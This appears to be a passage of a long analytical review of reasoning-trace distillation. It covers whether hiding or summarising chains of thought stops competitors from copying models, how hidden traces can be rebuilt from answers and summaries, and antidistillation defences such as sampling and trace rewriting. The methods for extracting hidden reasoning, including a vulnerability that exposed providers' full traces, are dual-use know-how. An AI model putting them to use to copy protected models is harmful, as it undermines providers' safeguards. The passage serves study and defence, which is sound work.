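| Anthropic | SWE-bench Verified | 80.4% | 71.8% | 0.89 |
| OpenAI, after RL | ExploitBench | 36.0% | 26.2% | 0.73 |
| OpenAI, after RL | SEC-bench Pro | 38.4% | 30.6% | 0.80 |

OpenAI's scores are for the largest reasoning budget it tried, which let the student models write up to about 520,000 tokens (by a weighted count) per task.

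In Anthropic's test, the student trained on full traces failed on 19.6% of the problems and the student trained on summaries failed on 28.2%, so summaries led to 44% more failures. That is a considerable handicap for a company that wants an agent to work unattended. The difference of 8.6 percentage points is 43 problems out of 500, which is probably too many to put down to the choice of problems. The figure of 0.89 may make the loss look small, partly because the scores are high.

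In Anthropic's programming test, the student learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, while Jiang's student did just as well without any explanation. This is probably because the two tests require very different work. A HumanEval+ problem requires one short function, and the description contains everything the model needs. In a SWE-bench problem, the model has to search through a large project, guess where the fault lies, test the guess and often abandon it. The final change may be three lines long, and a student that sees those lines learns what the repair was but not how to find it. The tool calls show which files the teacher opened, and the summary may include the main idea, but the reasons for dropping a wrong idea are mostly in the full reasoning trace.

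Finding a way to exploit a program is similar work, perhaps with even more dead ends, which may be why OpenAI's retained scores are lower still. The companies used different teachers, students and training, so little can be concluded from the order of their scores. But the results do suggest that hiding the trace protects long, exploratory work better than short tasks whose answers show how to do them. This suits the providers, because the accused laboratories were mostly collecting long agentic work.

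According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI draws the stronger conclusion that full traces in large quantities can teach skills beyond the original tasks, even if those tasks were all permitted. The experiment fits this, because the teacher had done defensive work and ExploitBench tests attacks. But the student trained on summaries also scored 26.2% on ExploitBench. The article doesn't give its score before the training, so it's unclear how much of that came from the summaries. If the earlier score was low, then summaries of permitted work also teach a good deal of attacking skill, and OpenAI shows summaries to its customers.

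### A small reasoning budget reverses the result

O’Shei reports only that students with exact traces did better than students with summaries. This is true at the largest budget, but when OpenAI allowed its students only about 16,000 tokens on ExploitBench, the student with summaries came out ahead:

| Reasoning budget | Full traces | Summaries | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 16,000 tokens | 13.6% | 18.0% | 1.32 |
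| about 520,000 tokens | 36.0% | 26.2% | 0.73 |

A student model learns the length of its teacher's reasoning as well as the content. A student trained on full traces tends to explore, check and start again, so with a small token budget it probably runs out before reaching an answer. One trained on summaries goes more directly to an answer. With a large budget, the student trained on full traces does better because it can use the extra tokens to recover from its mistakes, which the other hasn't learned to do as well.

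The two scores for each student fit this explanation. The larger budget is about 32 times the smaller one, or five doublings. Over that range, the student with full traces gained 22.4 points, about 4.5 per doubling, while the student with summaries gained 8.2, about 1.6 per doubling. If both had improved at a steady rate, their scores would have been equal at around 47,000 tokens, though this is a rough estimate from only two points on each curve. 日本時事新聞 gives no margins of error, and if the benchmark is small, chance could account for part of the 4.4-point reversal.

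Student models therefore seem to have learned from full traces mainly how to make good use of a long time to think. The value of this skill depends on the competitor's plans. A company that wants a cheap, quick assistant may do as well with summaries, which are easier to get and cost less to train on. Full traces have the largest advantage for those who can pay for half a million tokens per attempt, such as a laboratory that wants to top a benchmark or someone trying to break into a valuable system, which is the use that worries OpenAI most.

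OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a result that makes its own defence look less useful. The reversal means a single retained score for hidden reasoning is incomplete without the budget, and 许 gives no budget for Anthropic's 80.4% and 71.8%.

### What reinforcement learning makes up for

OpenAI also tested both students before RL, when they had only imitated the teacher. The table gives their scores at the largest budget:

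| Test | Stage | Full traces | Summaries | Gap in points | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before RL | 20.3% | 13.9% | 6.4 | 0.68 |
| ExploitBench | after RL | 36.0% | 26.2% | 9.8 | 0.73 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before RL | 13.3% | 1.5% | 11.8 | 0.11 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after RL | 38.4% | 30.6% | 7.8 | 0.80 |

On SEC-bench Pro, a light round of RL raised the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%. The student had probably learned more from the summaries than its first score suggested, but needed practice to turn this into finished solutions. Its retained score before RL was 0.11, so testing it only at that stage would have made summaries look almost worthless to a competitor.

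The students' starting success rates help to explain both the early gap and the recovery. The student trained on summaries scored 1.5% on the test, and at that rate it would have about a 22% chance of at least one success in a batch of 16 attempts. The student trained on full traces scored 13.3%, which raises the chance to about 90%, so it had much more to learn from at first. But 22% is enough to get started, and each improvement makes the next success more likely. The students' success rates on the RL problems may have been quite different from these test scores. If summaries had left the student at zero, RL might have had nothing to work with, and the gap could have stayed wide.

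The results on ExploitBench are less clear. The retained score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, but the gap in points grew from 6.4 to 9.8 because RL added more points to the score of the student trained on full traces. So the small amount of RL that OpenAI used did not simply cancel the benefit of full traces. The traces may have given that student habits that RL could build on, such as checking whether an attack has worked before going further.

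The SEC-bench Pro results support Nathan Lambert's view that RL makes distillation matter less, but the ExploitBench results, measured in points, don't. A laboratory with a serious RL programme would train for far longer than OpenAI did here, and we can't tell from these figures whether the remaining gaps would close. OpenAI says it is continuing the tests with other students and training procedures, which might settle the question.

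In both tests, though, the student trained on summaries scored higher after RL than the student trained on full traces had scored before it (26.2% against 20.3%, and 30.6% against 13.3%). For a competitor with only summaries, doing some RL of its own would have helped more in these tests than seeing the hidden reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of defences can give a false sense of security if they stop right after distillation, and Jiang's test stopped there.

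### What the missing starting scores would show

These results don't show how much of the possible gain a provider withholds by showing only summaries, because that depends on the student's starting score. Based on the retained scores, the share withheld is at least about 11% in Anthropic's experiment, about 20% on SEC-bench Pro after RL and about 27% on ExploitBench.

The true shares could be much higher. 许 doesn't report a starting score for Anthropic's student, but the formula shows how much it matters:

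| Assumed starting score on SWE-bench Verified | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.4 points | 71.8 points | 11% |
| 20% | 60.4 points | 51.8 points | 14% |
| 50% | 30.4 points | 21.8 points | 28% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 83% |

Summaries gave a student that could barely program at the start almost everything that traces could, but they gave next to nothing to one that was already a good programmer. Anthropic's defence looks excellent in the second case. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses have good models of their own, so the lower rows perhaps describe them better. But their losses can't be read directly off the table, because a stronger student would probably also have finished with different scores.

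OpenAI's experiment needs a different baseline, a third copy of the starting model that gets the same RL and nothing from the teacher. Both of its students had RL as well as the teacher's text, and a competitor would run RL in any case. If the third copy reached 25% on ExploitBench, the summaries would have added about one percentage point and the full traces about eleven. If it reached 5%, the summaries would have provided most of the gain that the full traces did. The published scores fit both cases, which would call for opposite policies on showing summaries.

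A provider deciding whether to show summaries at all would also want to test a student trained only on the answers and tool calls. The companies' experiments compare summaries with full traces, which measures the benefit of hiding the full trace but not how much a summary helps a student. Jiang's stripped answers can't replace this test, because they lack the explanations in a real answer and the teacher never had a trace to summarise. If summaries added nothing to what a student learns from the answers and tool calls, providers could show them without making distillation easier, and customers would keep some view of what an agent is doing.

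A full trace is much longer than its summary, so if both students learned from the same set of tasks, the one trained on full traces also had far more tokens to learn from. Some of its advantage may come from the extra text rather than the exact reasoning. If so, a competitor could make up part of the difference by sending more prompts and collecting more summaries, which the campaigns against Claude suggest competitors can easily do. Jiang kept the training set at 10,000 prompts throughout and lists this as a limitation. The accounts by 许 and 日本時事新聞 don't give the size of the companies' training sets, so we can't tell whether ten times as many summaries would have closed the gap or only made the student better at writing short answers.

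## Can a competitor rebuild the missing reasoning?

A competitor can rebuild the missing reasoning to a useful degree, at least in mathematics. It can have a second model write a plausible reasoning trace for each answer it has collected, and train its student model on these traces. In two tests where real traces helped students a lot, traces rebuilt from answers and summaries gave about half the benefit, and traces rebuilt from answers alone gave much less. But the students were small and most of the problems were short, so these results are weak evidence about the long agentic work that providers most want to protect.

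### The student doesn't need the original

A rebuilt trace can teach a student even if it differs from the teacher's original. Fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the text it is given, whoever wrote it, and most mathematics problems have several good derivations. Much of what students learn also consists of quite general habits, which a rebuilt trace can show too. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that distilled models use many more logical connectors than models without distillation, and more often try different approaches and monitor their own thinking.

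Still, an answer reveals little about the reasoning that led to it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in business, writes the teacher's probability of giving answer y to prompt x as a sum over all the traces r that it might have written first:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | r, x) × p(r | x)

Many different reasoning traces can lead to the same answer, so a competitor who sees only the answer y can't work out which trace r the teacher wrote. But the competitor doesn't need the original trace, only one that leads to y and is worth imitating.

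The idea is already in use, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

### Rebuilding R1's reasoning

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) report the main experiments in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They use an open reasoning model, whose traces anyone can read, to train a second model, the reconstructor, to write such a trace from only the question and the visible output. They then apply the reconstructor to the outputs of a teacher that hides its traces. In one setting the reconstructor is given the teacher's answer and a reasoning summary, and in the other it is given only the answer.

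Zhang and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and pretended that its traces were hidden, which let them compare the rebuilt traces with the real ones. The March version of the paper gives these figures for the setting with summaries:

| How the reconstructor learned | Average length in tokens | Word overlap with the real trace (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 979 | 35.4 |
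| Trained on traces from a weak open model | 4,972 | 52.8 |
| Trained on traces from R1 itself | 5,767 | 58.0 |
| (R1's real traces) | 6,131 | |

F1 combines the share of the rebuilt text's tokens that also occur in the real trace with the share of the real trace's tokens that occur in the rebuilt text. A score of 53 is not very impressive, because two people who solve the same problem will write many of the same numbers and words. The introduction to the March version also reports "81% token recovery", but this appears to be just the ratio of the lengths, 4,972 to 6,131, rather than a measure of recovered content.

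The weak open model has 1.5 billion parameters and was itself distilled from R1. It is the fairer test, because a competitor that could read the teacher's traces wouldn't need to rebuild them.

How closely rebuilt traces resemble the real ones matters less than how much a student learns from them. Zhang and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 examples of each kind. They also tested both students without this training, so we can calculate the share of the gain withheld, which the companies' published scores don't allow. The table shows two cases in which real traces helped a lot. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The rebuilt traces come from the reconstructor that learned from the weak model.

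| What the student trained on | Qwen, JEEBench | Gain withheld | Llama, MATH-500 | Gain withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3% | | 42.1% | |
| Answers | 21.6% | 144% | 44.0% | 89% |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0% | 128% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 29.7% | 91% | 44.8% | 85% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 36.3% | 48% | 50.2% | 54% |
| R1's real traces | 43.7% | 0% | 59.6% | 0% |

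A share above 100% means that the student ended up worse than it started. Hiding the trace therefore worked very well here against a competitor who trains only on what the API returns. When the competitor rebuilds the traces, hiding them withheld about half of the gain if the provider showed summaries, and most of it if the provider didn't. Showing summaries therefore weakens the defence, though mainly against a competitor who uses them to rebuild the traces.

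Rebuilt traces don't always recover about half of the gain from real ones. On JEEBench, they raised Llama's score from 16.6% to 24.2%, about the same as real traces did (23.8%). On MATH-500, R1's real traces raised Qwen's score only from 71.2% to 72.2%, so hiding them would withhold little benefit, and rebuilt traces would need to add only one percentage point to match them.

### Why bare answers can make a student worse

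Training Qwen on R1's answers without the reasoning lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%. This seems odd, since R1 is much better at math than Qwen.

The likely reason is that Qwen could already work through a problem step by step, and the training taught it to write less. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and the steps it writes down hold intermediate results that it can use later. Fine-tuning on short answers trains the student to produce the result after fewer steps, but it can't give a 7-billion-parameter model R1's ability to think the problem through first, which is what allows R1's answers to be short. The same problem probably explains why Jiang's student got worse at mathematics after training on stripped answers.

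The damage can be much larger. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen student on the answers of another open model, Qwen3-14B, and the student's MATH-500 score dropped from 71.0% to 25.5%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose slightly, from 15.8% to 17.6%, which fits the idea that a program contains much of the reasoning behind it.

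### The test on GPT-5.4 mini

Zhang and colleagues then turned to a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which really does hide its traces. Two of their comparisons look dramatic. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH-500 with rebuilt traces against 16.4% without them, and Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench against 19.7%. These two baselines are quite different things, and neither is the untouched student:

| | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench |
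|---|---|---|
| Untouched student | 42.1% | 28.3% |
| Baseline in the comparison | 16.4% (trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries) | 19.7% (trained on the weak open model's traces) |
| Trained on rebuilt traces | 52.4% (reconstructor learned from R1) | 31.6% (reconstructor learned from the weak model) |
| Trained on R1's public traces | 59.6% | 43.7% |

The 16.4% comes from a student that the training had badly damaged. Qwen scored even lower after training on the same material, with 1.6% on JEEBench and 0.0% on LiveCodeBench. This looks more like a failure to write answers in a form the test accepts than a loss of physics knowledge. A competitor would discard such a student. Compared with the student before this training, the rebuilt traces added 10.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen.

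The last row weakens the case for the attack, because in both cases the competitor would have done better by downloading R1's traces, which are free and legal to use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini (91.6% against 91.4% on MATH-500), so GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning had little to offer beyond R1's, and they expect rebuilding to be worthwhile when the teacher is much stronger than any open model. The 19.7% baseline approximates that situation by representing a competitor whose best openly available traces are poor. In five of the six combinations of student and test, such a competitor did better by using the poor traces to train a reconstructor than by training the student on them directly. Llama on MATH-500 was narrowly the exception.

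The argument is reasonable, but using such a weak model exaggerates the advantage of rebuilding. Laboratories in late 2026 can choose among open models far better than one with 1.5 billion parameters, so the real advantage probably lies between the two cases.

More data also helps. With the reconstructor that learned from R1, increasing the number of questions to GPT-5.4 mini from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 67.0% to 80.8% and its JEEBench score from 38.8% to 44.5%. This suggests that a competitor can partly make up for missing traces by buying more responses, which are cheap. Zhang and colleagues put the price of 10,000 responses at $173.28.

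The method looks fragile outside competition mathematics. When Lu and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, it worked on MATH-500, but the student scored only 23.9% on the mathematics part of JEEBench and 2.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.5% and 14.7% when trained on real traces, and 32.2% and 15.8% before training. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and chose each student's best version by its test scores, so these results aren't neutral evidence. But Zhang and colleagues also had trouble with programming, which they blame on traces that read like mathematics and on differences in format.

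### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

A reconstructor knows the answer before it starts, which may spoil the reasoning it writes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of reasoning for 935 mathematics problems. For one set, the model saw only the problem. For the other, it also saw the correct answer and was asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

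| Test | Trained on reasoning written blind | Trained on reasoning written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Every training example was correct, so checking the final answers would not have revealed the problem. In the second set, 47.4% of the traces stated the answer within their first fifth, compared with 26.6% in the first set. These traces justified an answer instead of working one out. A student that learns this habit has no answer to start from when it is given a new problem. The student trained on the second set wrote longer responses than the other student and failed to finish on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%.

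*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes the same failure in a different kind of distillation, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each token. In mathematics, students gained 0.3 from a teacher that was given the answer, compared with 8.1 from one that wasn't.

This is serious evidence against the simplest forms of rebuilding, though it doesn't rule the method out. Lee and colleagues found that asking the model to justify the answer caused nearly all of the loss. When the model saw the answer but wasn't asked to justify it, the loss on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to about one. Zhang's reconstructor also learned from traces whose author did not know the answer, so it probably learned to write as if it were still searching. Lee's student started at 95%, so it had a lot of accuracy to lose, whereas a weak student may gain more from a complete derivation than it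 loses from a bad habit.

Zhang and colleagues think rebuilt traces sometimes beat real ones because their reconstructor, which is given the answer, leaves out many of R1's dead ends. Llama, for instance, scored 62.0% on MATH-500 with rebuilt traces and 59.6% with real ones. But that difference is only 12 problems out of 500, and the reconstructor had learned from R1 itself. Clean reasoning may well suit short mathematics problems. However, OpenAI's student models seem to have learned from full traces mainly how to recover from mistakes when they have a large budget, and they can't learn that from traces without mistakes.

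### One reconstructor for many teachers

A newer method tries to reconstruct reasoning without summaries. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a single reconstructor on four families of open models. For each question and answer, they trained it to prefer the real trace over invented ones. They aim for it to infer a teacher's way of reasoning from the final response, even if it wasn't trained on that teacher.

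The training excluded a fifth model family, MiMo, so that it could serve as a test. An AI judge compared MiMo's real traces with traces rebuilt from MiMo's responses and with traces rebuilt from another model's responses to the same questions. The judge found the traces rebuilt from MiMo's own responses closer to the real ones about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A final response therefore carries some weak evidence of how the model that wrote it reasons.

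The results for students look stronger. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a student trained on rebuilt traces beat one trained on the teacher's real traces. With MiMo as the teacher, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored 22.6% on MATH-500, and the one trained on real traces scored 18.6%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial model with hidden traces, as the teacher, a student trained on rebuilt traces scored 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained on final responses alone.

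There are good reasons to discount this result. Four of the 12 comparisons use GPQA, a science test that normally offers four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but every student scored under 20%. The student was also a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that started at 0.2% on another multiple-choice test, so part of its improvement was presumably learning to give an answer at all. A model this small may also be unable to use long real traces, which would make them easy to beat.

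Shen and colleagues also tried Zhang's method without summaries. Their student scored 13.4 to 17.0% on MATH-500, about the same as its 15.0% before training. This agrees with the small gains Zhang and colleagues found without summaries. It also shows that the results depend heavily on the reconstructor, and better reconstructors will probably be developed.

### What changes after reinforcement learning

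All of these experiments stop before RL. Javaheri and colleagues expect a laboratory that wants the best possible model to add RL after distillation, and they first checked that this improves results. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after distillation alone, 24.3% after RL alone, and 30.5% after distillation followed by RL. The same order held for most of the small models they tried.

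Their explanation uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 is 50%, and so is its pass@16. Another model solves every problem one time in five. Its pass@1 is only 20%, but its pass@16 is 97%. The second model looks worse, yet it gives RL a success to reinforce on nearly every problem.

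Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly raises pass@k for large k, while RL is better at raising pass@1. In their explanation, fine-tuning heavily penalises the student whenever it gives a very low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it can't yet carry out well. RL rewards only what the student itself produces, so the student concentrates on approaches that already work and may never find the others.

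If this is right, a defence can lower the student's accuracy right after distillation and still fail, as long as the student has learned enough to succeed occasionally. Javaheri and colleagues point out that in an August risk report, Anthropic also measured distillation without any RL afterwards.

The test on summaries used an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B after RL, whose full traces were available. One model summarised the traces, and a weak model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, expanded the summaries into full solutions. The student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. One copy of the student was trained with RL but no text from the teacher, a baseline that OpenAI's published comparison lacks.

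| What the student imitated first | Average before RL | Average after RL | GSM8K after RL | Two harder tests after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% | 24.3% | 40.7% | 16.1% |
| Full traces | 19.8% | 30.5% | 48.7% | 21.5% |
| Expanded summaries | 14.9% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 21.8% |

On the harder tests, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, RL closed the gap completely. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than if it had learned nothing from the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably concentrate on the harder tests, because a competitor would target difficult problems. But over all three tests, showing summaries instead of traces withheld 61% of the gain, so the finding of "no gap" applies only to the harder tests. A second round of distillation and RL fixed the GSM8K score but opened a gap of about two points on the harder tests,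 in favour of full traces.

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that the APIs return. For the first two, they also had full traces, obtained through a vulnerability that they reported to the providers. After RL, the students trained on full traces averaged 29.1% (Claude) and 28.8% (GPT-5 mini). The researchers say the students trained on expanded summaries performed similarly, but give those scores only in a chart. These students also lost some accuracy on GSM8K with GPT-5 mini and Gemini, though not with Claude. Google had fixed the vulnerability, so Gemini's summaries could not be compared with full traces.

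### Does this carry over to frontier models?

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough to rebuild approximate traces. Their student, which has 3 billion parameters, reached 29.1% with full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30.5% with full traces from the open teacher, which has 14 billion. Claude is far more capable than that teacher, so the student evidently couldn't absorb what makes Claude's reasoning better. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a rebuilt trace loses that advantage, which is a reason to treat the conclusion with caution.

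The traces were also very short. Half of Claude's had 175 tokens or fewer, about a paragraph, so a summary can leave out little. OpenAI's students could write around 520,000 tokens for a single security task. A summary of reasoning that long has to omit nearly everything, including most of the wrong turns, which a reconstructor would have to invent.

The result also comes from a single student model. With Qwen2.5 students, the scores after RL were the same whether the student was first trained on full traces, expanded summaries or neither. Two other models were too weak for the comparison. All the tasks were mathematics problems with checkable answers. RL works best on such problems, and a final answer with its steps already reveals most of the method.

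Some of the gain could also come from the model that does the rebuilding. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with the open teacher. A student trained on solutions the expander wrote without summaries gained nothing on the harder tests, so the useful information did come from the teacher. Zhang and colleagues have no equally clean control. Their better reconstructor had learned from R1, and students trained on what it rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs were on the whole no better than students trained on R1's own traces. A serious competitor would use the strongest reconstructor it could get, which could solve many of the problems without help. The stolen summaries would then matter only for the remaining problems, where the competitor most needs a better teacher.

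Javaheri and colleagues already answer some of these objections. They made no effort to optimise their attack. Agents also reveal a lot as they work, because each tool call is visible and may come with a summary. A provider can't remove much of this without hurting its customers, since a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a competitor does. And a rebuilt trace doesn't have to be as good as the original. It only has to help the student occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before, and RL can then make those successes more frequent. This last argument is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on the student being small.

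It is also consistent with what the companies found. In OpenAI's experiment, the student trained on full traces kept a clear lead after RL, but the student it was compared with had trained on unexpanded summaries. In Javaheri's test with the open teacher, unexpanded summaries added practically nothing after RL, and the student benefited only when they were expanded. The companies' comparisons may therefore understate what a determined competitor could get from the same summaries, although their tasks are the kind for which rebuilding is hardest. OpenAI and Anthropic could find out by expanding their own summaries and training another student on them, since they already have the real traces for comparison.

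## Can reasoning be shown in a form that is poor training material?

A provider can show a reasoning trace that people can follow but that a student model learns little from. Researchers call this antidistillation. In experiments it works against students that train on unaltered traces, with retained scores from about 0.9 to below 0.2. But the best-studied method spoils some of the text for honest customers, and it loses much of its effect when a competitor cleans up the traces. Gentler methods look better so far, though mostly because they have been tested against weaker attacks.

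It might be possible to show reasoning in a form that is poor training material, because a trace can be correct and still train a model badly. Lee and colleagues found this with reasoning written to reach an answer that was already known.

### Steering the teacher's word choice

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher picks each token. A model normally draws the next token at random according to its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities towards tokens that should harm a student that learns to write them:

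q(w) = (1/Z) × exp(log p(w)/τ + λ × Δ(w))

Here p(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to token w after the text so far, and q(w) is the shifted probability. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Δ(w) estimates how much training on w would raise a student's loss on a chosen set of tasks. When the weight λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual. Raising λ harms the student more but also lowers the quality of the teacher's output.

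The provider doesn't know which student the competitor will train, so it estimates Δ with a stand-in, the proxy student. It makes two copies of the proxy, and adjusts one to be slightly worse at the tasks and the other to be slightly better. Then

Δ(w) = [log p_worse(w) − log p_better(w)] / 2ε

where ε is the size of the adjustment. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the better copy does, learning to write that token should pull a student in the wrong direction. The provider makes the copies once but has to run both for every token. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this roughly doubled the computation.

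Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives 60% to "add" and 40% to "double". If λ × Δ is 0 for "add" and 0.4 for "double", the probability of "double" rises to about 50%. If the teacher had instead given 99% to "add" and 1% to "double", the same λ × Δ values would raise "double" only to about 1.5%. So the method mostly affects choices where the teacher's probability is spread across several options.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%, a retained score of 0.86. Raising the teacher's temperature until its accuracy fell by the same amount didn't hurt the student. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4% and the student's from 52% to as low as 40%.

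The loss of one percentage point reflects only the accuracy of final answers, and customers also read the text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a cleaner version of the method, reports that the original can switch languages in the middle of an English problem and leave malformed fragments.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) includes a response that correctly solves a problem about a man and his dog, then adds the stray word "Palest" and repeats "xD" on line after line. Such repetition often continues until the response reaches its maximum length, and customers billed by the token would presumably pay for it.

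### Rewriting a finished trace

A provider can avoid damaging the answer by editing the reasoning trace after the teacher model has finished. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called PART, described in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*.

It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words contain little information about the problem, but they are hard for a student model to predict, and fine-tuning makes the largest corrections where the student gave the teacher's token a low probability. If that probability is p, the squared size of the correction is 1 − 2p + Σpᵢ², where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is close to zero when p is close to 1, and about 1 or more when p is close to zero. Ding and colleagues conclude that self-talk has an outsized influence on training.

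PART also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. People are used to this order, since mathematicians often state a lemma before proving it. But a language model that imitates this order has to write each conclusion before working through the steps that support it, which is much the same problem that Lee and colleagues found.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the rewriting, for about 4% extra computation when the teacher is as large as R1. The table shows students trained on 17,000 traces, with averages over four tests of mathematics, programming and science:

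| Student | Average, original traces | Average, PART | Retained score | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 25.9% | 0.80 | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 42.3% | 0.85 | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.8% | 49.8% | 0.82 | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8% | 63.7% | 0.91 | 54.17% | 46.88% |

The 14B student dropped to about the level of the 7B student trained on original traces. The 32B student lost the least, and its loss on AIME was about two of the 30 problems. That isn't encouraging for a provider whose competitors train far larger models, though four students are too few to establish a trend.

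More data didn't make up for the rewriting. The 7B student averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 rewritten traces from another dataset, less than it had reached with 17,000 original traces.

Ding and colleagues collected 31 questionnaires with 124 comparisons to measure how much readers lose. Most participants found PART's traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. But the researchers asked about information, and customers also read traces to see where a model hesitated. A trace that omits "Wait" and puts every conclusion first makes the model look more confident than it was. For someone supervising an agent, this could be worse than an obviously incomplete summary.

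Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, got much larger effects by having a second language model rewrite the whole trace. They used a model to search for the most harmful rewriting instruction, testing candidates on proxy students. The selected instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that obscures the reasoning for non-specialists. With this instruction, the GSM8K score of a Qwen2.5-1.5B student fell from 74.9% to 13.6%, a retained score of 0.18.

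The teacher's score rose by 2.9 points on GSM8K and by 22.3 on MATH, because the rewriter corrected mistakes. This is less of a free lunch than it looks. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, and a company that wants to protect its best model has no better one to do the rewriting. Tests with other combinations, using a Llama-3.2-3B student on GSM8K, are more realistic:

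| Teacher | Rewriter | Student, normal traces | Student, rewritten traces | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 0.15 |
| 7B | 7B | 57.7% | 30.2% | 0.52 |
| 120B | 120B | 54.5% | 19.9% | 0.37 |

In the last two rows, the teacher's accuracy hardly changed and the protection was still strong. However, the provider has to generate each trace twice, and the customer has to wait for the second version.

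The loss of readability is harder to judge. An AI judge rated the rewritten traces 3.73 out of 5 for readability, compared with 3.96 for the originals and 2.66 for antidistillation sampling. But a language model doesn't struggle with jargon as a customer would, and the rewriting instruction is meant to confuse non-specialists.

Very low student scores also overstate the benefit to the provider. Qwen3-4B scored 95.3% on GSM8K before any distillation and about 44% after training on rewritten traces. As with Jiang's stripped answers, a competitor would return to its earlier model, so the defence can withhold the whole gain from the traces but not much more. Hiding the trace does about the same, since the Qwen2.5-1.5B student scored 6.1% when it trained on final answers alone. The advantage of rewriting is that the provider can give customers something to read while losing little protection.

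Ordinary rewording gives no such protection. When Jiang paraphrased the teacher's responses or planted errors in some of them, the student's mathematics and code scores barely fell. A neutral paraphrase keeps the steps in order and in plain words, so the student presumably learns them anyway. Planted errors also make the product worse for customers, and a competitor can discard them by checking answers with a solver or running a program's tests. Jiang therefore treats the measured protection as an upper limit.

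### Deleting the sentences that direct the reasoning

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, change less of the text. They delete a few sentences called thought anchors, which strongly influence what the model writes afterwards. They find these sentences using attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Some parts of the model repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and the method scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from these parts while the model writes much later sentences. It then deletes up to a set number of sentences, starting with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work, and leaves the final answer unchanged.

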